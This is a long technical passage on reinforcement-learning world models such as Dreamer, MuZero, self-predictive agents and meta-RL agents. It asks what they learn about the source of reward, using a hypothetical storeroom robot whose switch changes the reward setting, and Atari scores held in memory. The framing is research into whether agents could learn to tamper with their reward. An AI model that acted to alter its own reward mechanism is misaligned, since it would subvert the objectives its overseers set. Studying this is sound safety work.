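Dreamer 4 applies the idea of learning from video first. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), the agent learns to play *Minecraft* from recordings, without interacting with the game during training. Its world model has two parts. A tokenizer compresses each video frame into a set of vectors, and a dynamics model predicts the vectors of later frames, given the player's actions. The dynamics model is a transformer, a network in which vectors called tokens exchange information through a process called attention.

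Training has three phases. In the first, the tokenizer learns to reconstruct frames and the dynamics model learns to predict them, without using rewards. In the second, the researchers add a policy head and a reward head and train them on labelled recordings. In the third, the policy improves by reinforcement learning on imagined video, with rewards from the reward head, while the transformer's weights stay frozen.

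The reward and policy heads read from extra "agent tokens", which also receive the current task, such as mining a log. These tokens can attend to everything else in the model, but nothing else can attend to them. An imagined frame therefore can't depend directly on which task the agent is performing or what reward the head predicts. Hafner and colleagues consider this crucial, since the model might otherwise predict that a tree will fall because the task is to collect wood, rather than because of what the player does.

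Reward can still influence the dynamics model through training, despite this one-way attention. In the second phase, the reward loss adjusts the same transformer that predicts the frames, although the researchers keep applying the video loss to preserve what the transformer has learned. The tokenizer is frozen by then, so if it discards a faint lamp from the image, the reward labels can't change that.

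The reward labels came from about 2,500 hours of recorded play by contractors, which OpenAI had collected for an earlier project. The recordings include logs of game events, such as breaking a block or making a tool. Hafner and colleagues used these logs to define 20 tasks and mark when a player had completed each one. The rewards were therefore computed from stored recordings, and no reward computer was present in the game world while the contractors played.

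This separation limits what the model can learn about the source of reward. It can learn the rule, such as a reward of 1 for mining a log, because the relevant events usually appear on screen. But nothing a contractor did in the game could change how the researchers would later label it, so the data contain no examples from which the model could learn that an action can alter the reward mechanism.

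Suppose someone trained a storeroom robot in the same way, on old recordings in which clerks sometimes pressed the switch. If a script later assigned a reward of 1 to every delivery, the model could learn that pressing the switch lights the lamp, but the reward head would learn that the lamp doesn't affect the reward, which is true of the script's labels. If the robot were then connected to the live computer, its model would fail the switch test, even though it predicts every image correctly. If the labels instead came from a log of the rewards the computer gave at the time, the reward head could learn that a lit lamp means a reward of 10 per box.

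The task input is similar to θ because it determines which reward function applies. The same frame can earn a reward under "mine a log" and none under "craft a stick". The reward head receives the task directly, so it can distinguish these cases. But the researchers choose the task, and no imagined action can change it. During evaluation, the agent follows a fixed list of tasks, from collecting logs to mining diamonds, and the world model doesn't predict when the task will change.

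Dreamer 4's world model predicts fairly well how actions affect visible mechanisms. People playing inside the model completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as placing blocks and riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model in the comparison. It also needed few action labels. With labels for only 100 hours of its training video, it reached 85% to 100% of the accuracy it gets from a full set, depending on the measure.

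In another test, the model was trained with action labels only from *Minecraft*'s ordinary landscape, then had to predict the effects of actions in two other regions, for which it had only unlabeled video. It gained about 76% to 80% of the benefit of full action labels. After training on video of a clerk pressing the switch, a similarly trained model might predict that its own press would light the storeroom lamp, provided it had learned from other examples how its actions move its arm.

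Dreamer 4's dynamics model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of video. Its memory is shorter than that of earlier versions, whose recurrent state has no fixed time limit. If a press leaves no visible sign, the model can't use it to predict rewards more than 9.6 seconds later.

### Reward finetuning in a reproduction of Dreamer 4

Hansen and Wang tested more directly whether learning to predict reward changes a model that has already learned from video. They built a smaller, 350-million-parameter version of Dreamer 4 and trained it without rewards on 200 simulated control tasks. They then trained two versions of the dynamics model for another 30,000 steps. One also learned to predict rewards, and errors in those predictions could change the dynamics model. The other continued without rewards.

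The two versions gave almost the same results on held-out recordings:

| Measure | Without reward | With reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reconstruction quality (decibels) | 35.67 | 35.68 |
| Gain of predicted video over repeating the last frame (decibels) | 3.01 | 3.14 |
| Sensitivity to actions | 1.67 | 1.62 |

The first row is the least informative, because reconstruction quality depends on the tokenizer, and the extra steps trained only the dynamics model. The other two rows could have changed, but did so only slightly. The last row is the ratio of the model's prediction error with shuffled actions to its error with the correct actions, so a value close to 1 means the model's predictions depend little on the agent's actions.

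Even these measures could miss a change that matters for the reward mechanism. For example, one of the 200 tasks might include a lamp that covers 2×2 pixels of a 224×224 image. If a model with the reconstruction quality in the table began to draw the lamp completely wrong in every frame, the quality for that task would fall by about 1.1 decibels, but the average over all tasks would fall by less than 0.01 decibels. The comparison suggests that reward finetuning has little effect on the overall quality of the predicted video, but it doesn't show whether the dynamics model becomes better at tracking a small detail that determines reward.

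Hansen and Wang's experiments on new tasks are more relevant to the switch test. On ten tasks outside the training set, the original model's sensitivity to actions was only 1.12, and they consider a model to be ignoring actions if it falls below 1.1. Finetuning on 50 recordings per task raised the sensitivity to 1.55 when the agent in the recordings did nothing, 2.00 when it acted randomly, and 2.42 when a human played. Whether a storeroom model learns what the switch does may therefore depend more on the kind of behaviour in its recordings than on whether they include rewards during video training.

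## Models without a decoder that predict their own future states

Dreamer's decoder trains its latent state to record visible details, but a model without a decoder can also have training targets beyond MuZero's reward, value and policy. A self-predictive model learns to predict the vector that its own encoder will compute from a later observation. Its loss can depend on events that have no effect on reward, even though it never reconstructs an image.

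### The self-predictive loss

In the simplest version, an encoder f turns each observation into a vector called an embedding. A predictor g takes the current embedding and action and forecasts the next embedding. Training minimises the squared error:

‖g(f(oₜ), aₜ) − f(oₜ₊₁)‖²

Suppose the storeroom robot presses the switch while the lamp is off. The predictor forecasts the embedding that follows the press, and the encoder computes the target from the next camera image. If the embedding encodes whether the lamp is on, a predictor that ignores the press makes an error, and training corrects the error.

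The encoder can also avoid the error by leaving out the lamp. In the extreme case, called collapse, it gives the same vector for every image, the predictor outputs that vector, and the loss is zero. Collapse can happen because the network produces its own target. By contrast, Dreamer's decoder has to match a real image, and MuZero's reward head has to match a real reward.

### What prevents collapse

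The most common remedy is to stop the gradient at the target, f(oₜ₊₁). Training then adjusts the encoder to make the current embedding more informative about the next one, but not to make the next one easier to predict. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this works for a linear model whose predictor always fits the current embeddings as well as possible. The remaining errors are then uncorrelated with the predictor's inputs, so each update rotates the embedding's dimensions together without shrinking them or changing the angles between them. This prevents dimensions that start out different from merging. In small random environments, the dimensions began to merge when the researchers let gradients flow through the target or added noise to the predictor.

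The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, found a similar pattern in them. They trained agents with 50-dimensional latent states on simulated robots and estimated how many independent directions those states used. When the gradients weren't stopped, the number fell far below 50 and the agents earned less reward. Stopping them reduced the problem.

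A redundancy-reduction loss penalises dimensions that don't vary or that duplicate one another. Reward prediction also rules out a constant latent state, since a constant can't predict a reward of 1 for a delivery in one scene and 10 for a delivery in another. However, it preserves only the distinctions that affect reward, and the lamp isn't one of them if θ never changes.

### EfficientZero, TD-MPC2 and MuDreamer

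EfficientZero, introduced in 2021, added a self-predictive loss to MuZero so that it could learn from less data. TD-MPC2, a 2023 agent for continuous control, plans in latent space and combines self-prediction with reward and value prediction. Neither has a decoder, but unlike MuZero, both are trained to predict the next latent state.

In *MuDreamer*, Burchi and Timofte (2024) applied MuZero's approach to Dreamer 3. They cut off the decoder's gradients and trained the latent state to predict reward, value, whether the episode continues, and which action the agent just took. They kept Dreamer's KL terms, which already make the latent state partly self-predictive. On some tasks the encoder's features still collapsed to constants until Burchi and Timofte added batch normalisation, which rescales features using their mean and spread across a batch.

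MuDreamer averaged 784.7 on 20 visual control tasks, compared with 739.6 for Dreamer 3. Without the action and value heads, its average fell to 505.4. Predicting actions could help a model learn about the switch even if θ never affected the training rewards, because a newly lit lamp is evidence that the robot has just pressed the switch. But the position of the robot's arm might also reveal the press, and then the model could predict the action without using the lamp.

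When Burchi and Timofte replaced the backgrounds with videos of driving cars, MuDreamer's average score was 517.0 and Dreamer 3's was 83.6. In sample images, Dreamer 3's decoder reconstructed details of the background but not the robot's body. A decoder that was given MuDreamer's latent states, without influencing them, reconstructed the body against a blurred background.

### Dreamer-CDP and the Crafter results

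In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) replaced Dreamer 3's decoder with a network that predicts the next observation's embedding from the recurrent state. The loss is the negative cosine similarity between the prediction and the embedding, so it depends only on their directions. They stopped the gradient at the embedding and gave the predictors a higher learning rate to keep them close to the best fit that Tang and colleagues' proof assumes.

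The agent was tested on Crafter, a simplified *Minecraft*-style game with sparse rewards. Its score favours breadth, so reaching a new achievement in 1% of episodes adds more than raising another's success rate from 90% to 100%.

| Agent | Crafter score (%) |
|---|---:|
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2 ± 2.1 |
| Dreamer 3 (published result) | 14.5 ± 1.6 |
| Dreamer-CDP, reward gradients stopped | 12.7 ± 1.6 |
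| MuDreamer | 7.3 ± 2.6 |
| Dreamer-CDP without the KL terms | 6.3 ± 1.9 |
| Dreamer-CDP without the self-predictive loss | 3.2 ± 1.2 |

The difference between Dreamer-CDP and Dreamer 3 isn't statistically significant (p = 0.10), and Dreamer 3 collected more reward in total, 11.7 against 9.8.

In the version that scored 3.2, the reward head could still shape the latent state, as could the continuation head and the KL terms. So in Crafter, reward was far from enough to produce a useful latent state with this design. This may be partly because an agent that achieves little receives few rewards, and so has little to learn from. MuDreamer kept 64% of its control score with a similar set of losses, and many of those control tasks give some reward at nearly every step. Reward alone therefore seems to shape a latent state more when it varies often. A storeroom that gives a reward for every box provides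 frequent evidence about boxes, and also about θ if θ changes.

Dreamer-CDP kept 78% of its score when the reward gradients were stopped. Self-prediction had evidently captured much of what the agent needed, and the reward head could still learn to predict reward from it. The drop in score suggests that the reward gradients also add something to the latent state, but we can't tell from a game score what that is.

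### R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer

Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, use redundancy reduction in place of a decoder. A linear layer turns the latent state into a vector k of the same length as the embedding e of the current observation. Over a batch of data, the program computes the correlation Cᵢⱼ between dimension i of k and dimension j of e. It then minimises

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

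with α = 0.0005. The first sum falls as each dimension of k tracks the matching dimension of e, and the second discourages duplication. A constant k has zero correlation with everything, so it incurs the full penalty of 1 in every dimension. The loss compares vectors from the same time step, which leaves prediction of the future to the KL terms.

This loss treats a small lamp differently than an image loss does. The program rescales every dimension to the same spread before it computes the correlations. If the lamp's brightness has its own dimension in e, a latent state that ignores the lamp adds 1 to the loss, however few pixels the lamp covers. But the encoder must already have put the lamp in e, and the stopped gradient prevents the loss from adjusting e as a target.

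Morihira and colleagues tested agents on small objects by shrinking the important parts of five control tasks, in one case reducing a target to a third of its size. R2-Dreamer did much better than the agents with decoders and those that relied on randomly shifted images to prevent collapse. Adding such shifts to R2-Dreamer made it worse on these tasks, perhaps because the shifts distort small details.

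*Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) introduced NE-Dreamer. A transformer reads the past latent states and actions and predicts the embedding of the next observation rather than the current one, with the same type of correlation loss. On four memory and navigation tasks in a 3D environment, NE-Dreamer did substantially better than Dreamer 3 and R2-Dreamer. Keeping the transformer but moving the target back to the current step removed nearly all of the gain.

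Bredis and colleagues also trained decoders on the frozen latent states. In their examples, the images decoded from NE-Dreamer's states kept the relevant objects from frame to frame, while those from Dreamer and R2-Dreamer sometimes lost an object although the scene hadn't changed. A similar model might better retain information about a lit lamp after the robot turns away, but these images don't measure how much information the latent states contain.

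### Which features the latent state must keep

Ni and colleagues define an ideal version of these models, the self-predictive abstraction. Let z be the latent state that the encoder computes from a history h. For every history and action a, it must satisfy

E[r | h, a] = R(z, a)

P(z′ | h, a) = P(z′ | z, a)

for some functions R and P of the latent state and the action. Under the first condition, knowing the full history wouldn't improve the forecast of expected reward. Under the second, it wouldn't improve the forecast of the next latent state, z′. A constant satisfies the second condition, so that condition requires nothing of z unless it is combined with another, such as the first.

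Working backwards from reward shows which features z needs. If θ varies and the lamp shows it, z must record the lamp, because the expected reward depends on the lamp. z must also record whatever helps predict the lamp, such as a supervisor walking towards the switch, and whatever helps predict the supervisor. It can leave out a light on a coffee machine that affects none of these. A latent state that had to predict the next image would also have to record that light.

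An experiment by Ni and colleagues is consistent with this difference. They added between 16 and 256 dimensions of random noise to the observations of simulated robots. As they added more dimensions, agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than self-predictive ones. On 20 grid-world tasks with clean observations and sparse rewards, the agents that predicted observations did better.

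A model that met the conditions exactly would pass the switch test, because the conditions cover every action. It would also pass the setting test whenever the history revealed θ. Real training covers only the recorded actions, so if the robot has never pressed the switch, the model has to extrapolate to predict what a press would do.

Ni and colleagues also prove that the latent state can contain the information needed to predict reward without a reward head. If a model predicts its next latent state correctly and the agent has learned Q(z, a), the best return available after taking action a, then

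R(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ E[maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′)]

In the storeroom with γ = 0.9, the best plan when the lamp is dark is to press and then deliver, which is worth 90. Delivering one box first is worth 1 + 0.9 × 90 = 82. Subtracting 0.9 × 90 = 81 from 82 gives the payment of 1. When the lamp is lit, the same calculation gives 100 − 0.9 × 100 = 10. The values and the latent dynamics together are therefore enough to calculate both payments.

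### Persistence, actions and limited space

A real latent state has limited room, so it also matters which features the self-predictive loss favours. For a linear model, under strong simplifying assumptions, Tang and colleagues show that the loss favours the eigenvectors of the environment's transition matrix with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a pattern of values across states that one step of the environment only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For example, a lamp that flips with probability p at each step has a transition matrix with rows (1 − p, p) and (p, 1 − p), and eigenvalues 1 and 1 − 2p. The first eigenvalue belongs to a constant pattern, which carries no information about the lamp. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *R2R2* that every transition matrix has this constant pattern. The second eigenvalue measures the lamp's persistence. It is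 0.998 if the lamp flips once in 1,000 steps and 0 if it flips half the time, so the loss favours a lamp that rarely changes.

Giving the predictor the agent's action can reverse this ranking, according to *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Suppose each press toggles the lamp, and the robot presses and delivers equally often. The lamp's eigenvalue is 1 for delivering and −1 for pressing. Without the action, the criterion uses only the average eigenvalue, which is 0, so representing the lamp doesn't help the predictor. With the action, the criterion becomes the average of the squared eigenvalues, which is 1, the maximum. The loss then favours features that the agent's own actions change, provided the data contain those actions. This calculation doesn't cover the original one-way switch, because the paper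 assumes that each action's transitions are equally likely in both directions.

Self-predictive models can also learn useless features because those features persist. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) trained models without reward on 17-frame sequences of a dot moving over a noisy background. When the noise changed every frame, a linear probe could find the dot in the self-predictive models' latent states. When the noise stayed fixed within each sequence but differed between sequences, the probe could no longer find the dot in those models. It could still find the dot in models with a decoder until the noise was more than 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

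Sobal and colleagues explain the failure by noting that an encoder can reach zero loss by copying the fixed noise. *H-JEPA* (2026) objects that this shows only that such a solution exists, not that minimizing the loss leads to it. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) gives a reason why it would. Its models have an extra loss that prevents collapse by forcing the latent state to contain a specified amount of variation. The paper proves that ideal training then selects the features that are most predictive of their own future, among all sets of features with that amount of variation. A background that is fixed within an episode but differs between episodes supplies variation and can be predicted without error.

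### The lamp and the switch

If θ is 1 throughout training, the dark lamp is perfectly predictable but never varies, so the self-predictive loss is the same whether or not the latent state represents it.

If a supervisor sets θ before each episode, the lamp supplies up to one bit of variation that is trivial to predict. The arrangement of the shelves might supply many more bits that are just as easy to predict, so information about the shelves could fill a small latent state. *MotionJEPA* (2026) reports a comparable problem in four simple control environments. When each episode had a different, unchanging patch of wood grain as its background, a self-predictive model became much worse at planning. In the storeroom, the reward loss could keep information about the lamp in the latent state because the forecast payment depends on the lamp.

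If θ changes at random at every step, training a model only to predict its own future states favors leaving the lamp out of its latent state. Levy and colleagues cite an experiment in which a random visual cue determined which action earned a reward. A probe could barely recover the cue from the latent state of a model trained without reward. The cue's link to reward made no difference because the model didn't have to predict reward.

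The loss can still favour keeping an unpredictable lamp in the latent state if the lamp helps predict something else there. This could happen if clerks brought out more boxes whenever the lamp was lit. Levy and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that changes at random but determines whether a cyclist will stop. In their tests on image sequences, forcing a model to keep one feature could also strengthen another whose future values the first helped predict, at the expense of competing features. A reward loss that keeps the lamp in the latent state might therefore also strengthen the model's record of what the clerks are doing.

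Once the embedding includes the lamp, the model can learn that a press lights it, even from episodes without deliveries, much as Dreamer can from images. If the lamp is broken, the next embedding contains no information about θ, so self-prediction does not train the model to remember an earlier press. Only losses that depend on later rewards can do that.

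## The score on an Atari screen and the memory that sets the reward

Researchers have tested both MuZero and Dreamer on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Most of these games show the score on the screen, but the software that trains the agent takes the reward from the console's memory. The displayed score therefore gives the agent information about the reward but doesn't cause it.

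### From memory to reward

The standard software for these experiments is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), introduced by Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2013), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. It runs each game in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console, including its 128 bytes of memory. The game's own code keeps the score in a few of those bytes. After each action, ALE reads them and, in most games, returns the change since the last reading:

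reward = new score − old score

*A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) notes that developers have to write this step separately for each game. The *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual (v.0.6.0)* (Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare, 2017) documents an interface in which the command that performs an action returns the reward as a number, and the screen is a separate output.

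Training code often alters the number again. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes agents that keep only the sign of each reward, a practice called clipping. A 7-point gain and a 1-point gain then both give a reward of 1. MuZero uses the milder compression described earlier.

The game draws the digits on the screen from the stored score, so the digits and the reward have a common cause. Painting over the digits wouldn't change the reward. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found that the score display in Breakout updates one time step after the reward arrives, which is too late to cause it.

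The stored score differs somewhat from a mechanism setting like θ. A box in the storeroom gives a reward of 10 for as long as θ is 10, but a brick in Breakout gives the same reward whether the score is 5 or 500. If someone added 100 to the stored score, ALE would return an extra reward of 100 once, and later bricks would give the same rewards as before. A setting in the code outside the game, such as a number by which ALE multiplied every change in score, would be closer to θ. *HackAtari* (2024), a set of tools for altering Atari games, lets researchers change the reward at each step, for example to encourage peaceful play in shooting games. In ordinary play, the agent's joystick actions can't alter the code outside the game, and the screen doesn't show what that code does.

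### What each model has reason to store in Breakout

In Breakout, the agent sees the paddle, the ball and the remaining bricks, with the score and the number of lives left shown above them. Each brick is worth 1, 4 or 7 points, depending on its colour. Suppose the score is 100 and the ball breaks a red brick, worth 7. The game removes the brick and changes the score in memory to 107, and ALE returns a reward of 7, but the score on the screen changes one step later.

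Dreamer's image loss favours storing the digits at the top of the screen because the decoder has to redraw them, though they cover few pixels. To predict the next reward, a model needs the path of the ball and the colour of the brick in its way, but not the score. The number of lives matters more than the score because an agent on its last life can expect less future reward. MuZero's value loss therefore favours storing the number of lives and usually ignoring the score.

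The score does become useful near the end of a wall. A full wall is worth 432 points, and the game supplies a second wall but no third. When one red brick remains, breaking it makes another 432 points available if the score is 425, but earns only the last 7 points if the score is 857. The two screens can look identical apart from the digits, so an agent good enough to clear walls has a reason to store which wall it is on. It can get this from the score, but it needs only one bit of the score's information.

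A model can also learn much of the reward rule from the display without receiving any rewards. In *Diffusion for World Modeling*, Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) trained DIAMOND, a world model that generates future frames by removing noise from an image step by step. In its imagined Breakout games, the displayed score reliably rises by 7 when a red brick breaks. The network that generates the frames learns only from images and actions, while a separate network predicts reward. If the training code clipped rewards, the reward network would learn to predict 1 for the same brick. It would then have learned the rule that ALE and the training code apply together, while the frames would still show the game's own scoring rule.

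### Probing for the score

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, built a benchmark for testing what networks store about Atari games. They used the source code of 22 games to identify which bytes of memory hold the score, the positions of objects and other variables. They then trained encoders without reward, froze them, and fitted linear probes to predict these variables. The table gives F1 scores, for which 1 is perfect, on frames from random play:

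| Encoder | Score, clock, lives and similar displays, all games | Player's score in *Boxing* |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained network | 0.58 | not reported |
| Autoencoder, which redraws the current frame | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Prediction of the next frame's pixels | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| ST-DIM, which has no decoder | 0.87 | 0.88 |

ST-DIM learns to match parts of one frame with the next frame and to tell that next frame apart from others. Frequently changing digits can help with this task, however few pixels they cover. The two pixel-based encoders incur only a small loss if they draw the digits badly, and Anand and colleagues say this is probably why such models miss small objects. Dreamer's image loss has the same weakness, but Dreamer also has a memory and a reward head, so these numbers don't show how well it would store a score.

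The untrained network's F1 of 0.58 shows that much of this information can pass through random weights, so a successful probe need not mean that training favoured storing it. Anand and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on frames from the play of an agent that had learned from reward without a world model. Probes of that agent's network had an average F1 of 0.27 across all variables, compared with 0.38 for an untrained network. Training on reward seems to have made the state of the game harder to read from the network, but this average doesn't isolate the game score, and MuZero's training differs in many ways.

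Zhang later used the same annotations on the world models IRIS and DIAMOND. Linear probes recovered the Breakout score almost perfectly from both, with an R² of 1.0000. A linear probe on the raw pixels did nearly as well, at 0.9998. These probes may not have relied on the score digits, because during the first wall the score equals the total value of the missing bricks, which a linear probe can calculate from the gaps.

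An ablation by Zhang leaves the same ambiguity. IRIS divides each frame into 16 tokens. Replacing the token that covers the score and part of the wall disrupted its predictions more than replacing any other, changing about half of the predicted tokens. The digits, the bricks or both could be responsible.

No published study appears to have probed MuZero or Dreamer specifically for the score. The closest evidence for MuZero is from Guei and colleagues, who found that the decoded scores tended to blur as they unrolled the model in Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. A model that can predict reward without the digits might well lose them like this. But the ball and the paddle also blurred, and the agent can't play without those, so the blurring doesn't show that the score was lost because it was unnecessary. Uncertainty could also cause it. If a deterministic model can't predict whether a brick will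 break on the next step, the image with the lowest average error is a blend of the two possible scores, such as 100 and 107. The decoder was also trained jointly with the model, so these images may not reflect what plain MuZero represents.

### Removing or changing the displayed score

Michaud, Gleave and Russell tested whether reward predictors rely on the score display. They trained networks to predict the reward from the last four frames, including the frame that arrives with the reward. They then blurred small regions of the input to see which ones affected the prediction. The position of the ball mattered most in *Breakout*, and the score display mattered most in *Seaquest*. That display updates at the same time as the reward arrives, so a network can detect a reward from a change in the digits without representing what happened in the game.

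When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the Breakout predictions stayed the same, while those for *Seaquest* became much noisier. The noisy predictions still contained useful information. New *Seaquest* agents trained on them without the display averaged 540 points, compared with 712 for agents trained on predicted rewards with the display. Removing the display lowered the average for agents trained on the true reward even more, from 1,746 to 934, so the reward predictor may not explain the drop from 712 to 540.

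Dreamer could take the same shortcut in *Seaquest*, because its reward head predicts each reward from a latent state that already includes the frame that came with it. MuZero can't use the change in the digits, because it has to predict the reward from the previous latent state and the action, before that frame exists. Dreamer has no new frame in imagination either, so the shortcut would work there only if the model could predict when the digits would change. To do that, it would still need to have learned which events score points.

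In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) changed the score while a trained agent with no world model played *Amidar*, a game in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. In separate tests, they reset the score to 0 every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, or made it fall from 3,000. Every change affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. Resetting or randomising the score clearly harmed its play.

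Atrey and colleagues considered that the agent might have used the score to keep its place in a memorised route, since *Amidar* is deterministic. They changed the score in the game's state and let the game redraw the screen, so the stored score and the digits presumably changed together. But the trained agent received only images, so any effect on its choices had to come through the screen. Its behaviour therefore depended on a display that had no role in setting the reward.

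### Changing the digits without the memory

An experimenter could change the score digits in each frame before the agent receives it, while leaving the game's memory alone. The rewards would stay the same, so a model that correctly represents their source should predict the same rewards as before. There appears to be no published test of this on MuZero or Dreamer, so the predictions that follow are inferences from how the two systems work.

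Changing the score displayed in Breakout should not much affect the reward either model predicts for the next brick, because the ball and the bricks already determine it. Dreamer's latent state should still change if it stores the digits, while a MuZero model that ignores the score should produce nearly the same latent state.

The value forecast is a better test. Suppose one red brick remains and the experimenter paints 857 over the true score of 425. This picture can occur in a real game, so any error is unlikely to come from an unfamiliar image. The game will still supply a second wall, but a model that uses the digits to tell which wall it is on would wrongly forecast that almost no reward remains. MuZero could make this error even though it has no decoder, if training on its value loss had led it to use the score.

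In *Seaquest*, the experimenter could raise the score shown on screen for a single frame without changing the score in memory, which ALE uses to compute the reward. If Dreamer's reward head had learned to predict reward from the displayed digits, it would predict a reward that ALE never gave. The model would then be using the displayed score as if it caused the reward.

### Changing the memory without the digits

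The opposite experiment is to add 100 to the stored score and paint the old digits over the new ones. ALE would return the extra 100, but neither agent could predict it, because the images and actions would be the same as without the change.

The experimenter would need to find the right bytes. *HackAtari* reports that some games store one property in several places and constantly overwrite some of the copies. In Pong, for example, two bytes encode the position of the opponent's paddle. If a game kept a second copy of the score just for drawing, changing that copy would change the digits on the screen but not the reward.

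Training on such changes could alter the forecasts. If the extra 100 came at random, both models could learn only to raise their average forecast. If it came whenever the paddle touched the left edge, both could learn to predict it from the paddle's position, because missing it would increase the reward loss. Dreamer's image loss would not help, since the digits drawn on the screen would never show the bonus. But a model could predict every reward with the rule "touching the left edge adds 100 to the reward", without representing the stored score or the experimenter who changes it.

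## Agents that receive past reward as an input

Standard MuZero and Dreamer can respond to a surprising reward only after further training, unless the reward leaves a visible trace. This is a serious handicap when the agent doesn't know at the start what earns a reward. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one within a few episodes, usually without changing its weights. Two tasks may look identical and differ only in what they reward, so the agent has to work out its task from the rewards it receives. Designers therefore feed past rewards into the network that builds the latent state.

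### What one payment reveals

Suppose the storeroom lamp is broken, and before each episode a supervisor sets θ to 1 or 10 with equal odds. The robot then delivers 50 boxes. If a model doesn't receive past rewards, its best forecast is again 5.5 for every box, and its squared errors add up to 1,012.5 over the episode.

If the model does receive past rewards, the first delivery settles the question. After a payment of 10, Bayes' rule gives

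P(θ = 10 | r = 10) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The model still makes an error of 20.25 on the first box, but it can predict the other 49 rewards exactly by storing one bit. It can then pass the setting test, including the stricter version, although no image shows θ.

An agent needs more payments to infer the setting when the payments are noisy. Suppose the computer pays 10 for 80% of deliveries under the high setting and for 20% under the low one, and otherwise pays 1. Each payment of 10 multiplies the odds of the high setting by 4, and each payment of 1 divides them by 4. If the odds start even, two payments of 10 raise them to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. The latent state then has to store a degree of belief about the setting.

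Whether training favours storing θ depends on the training objective. If delivering is the best action for both values of θ, an agent trained only to maximise its return gains nothing by remembering θ. Remembering θ does help if the robot can also earn 5 per step by tidying shelves. Over 50 steps, a robot that delivers one box and then chooses the better job earns 500 when θ is 10 and 1 + 49 × 5 = 246 when θ is 1, an average of 373. A robot that can't use past rewards does best by always delivering, which earns 275 on average. Training a model to predict reward favours storing θ even when there are no shelves to tidy.

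### RL² and VariBAD

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trains a recurrent network to act in this setting without a world model. At each step, the network receives the current state or image, its last action, the resulting reward and a flag that shows whether the episode has ended. It keeps its memory across several episodes of one task and resets it before the next task. Training maximises the total reward over all episodes of a task, so the agent can benefit from using the first episode to explore.

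"RL²: Fast Reinforcement Learning via Slow Reinforcement Learning" tests RL² on bandit problems, in which each of several arms gives a reward with an unknown probability. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, RL² collected an average total reward of 83.5, compared with 82.8 for a close approximation to a Bayes-optimal method and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it collected 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the same approximation. In small mazes with a randomly placed target, its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, although it sometimes failed to retain the target's location.

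VariBAD adds a model that predicts rewards. In the design of Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, an encoder reads the past states, actions and rewards and produces a probability distribution over a latent variable m, which stands for the unknown task. A decoder then uses m to predict the whole sequence of states and rewards, including those still to come:

p(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, m) and p(rᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ₊₁, m)

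The policy receives the current state and the distribution over m. In the experiments, only the model's loss trained the encoder, so the contents of m depended on what helped to predict states and rewards.

In one test, the agent had to find an invisible goal in a grid of 25 cells. It received a reward of 1 on the goal cell and −0.1 elsewhere. As it explored, the decoder stopped predicting the goal reward for cells the agent had visited and spread the probability over the unvisited cells. Once the agent reached the goal, the model had inferred which reward rule was in force, and the variance of m fell almost to zero.

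VariBAD assumes that this rule stays the same throughout a task, so it can represent a hidden θ that someone set before the task began, but not one that changes during it. If the robot presses the switch halfway through and nothing visible changes, the same delivery gives a reward of 1 before the press and 10 after it. The decoder has to predict both rewards from the same state, action and m, so it can't get both right. A model that updates its latent state at every step doesn't have this restriction.

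### MAMBA

Dreamer is such a model, and Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues (2024), in *MAMBA*, adapted its third version to meta-reinforcement learning. They added the latest reward and the time step to the observation:

o′ₜ = [oₜ, rₜ, t]

Dreamer 3 trains on 64-step stretches of stored experience that can start anywhere, so they may leave out useful information from an earlier episode. MAMBA instead encodes the whole series of episodes from the beginning. To save computation, it starts training on shorter sequences and lengthens them as the model improves.

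In the Rooms-3 test, the MAMBA agent passes through three rooms, each with an invisible goal in one corner, and has to reach the goals in order. It observes only its own coordinates, so it needs the reward as an input to tell a corner with a goal from an empty one. Its average return was 156.2 with that input and 11.5 without it.

The table compares average returns on this task and three others. Rooms-6 has six rooms, and in the Reacher tasks a two-jointed arm has to find one or three hidden targets.

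| Task | RL² | VariBAD | Dreamer 3, same network sizes | MAMBA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rooms-3 | 108.0 | 158.7 | 142.6 | 156.2 |
| Rooms-6 | 64.9 | −11.0 | 71.0 | 94.5 |
| Reacher-1 | 595.8 | 473.7 | 503.4 | 655.5 |
| Reacher-3 | 390.6 | 0.2 | 76.9 | 325.0 |

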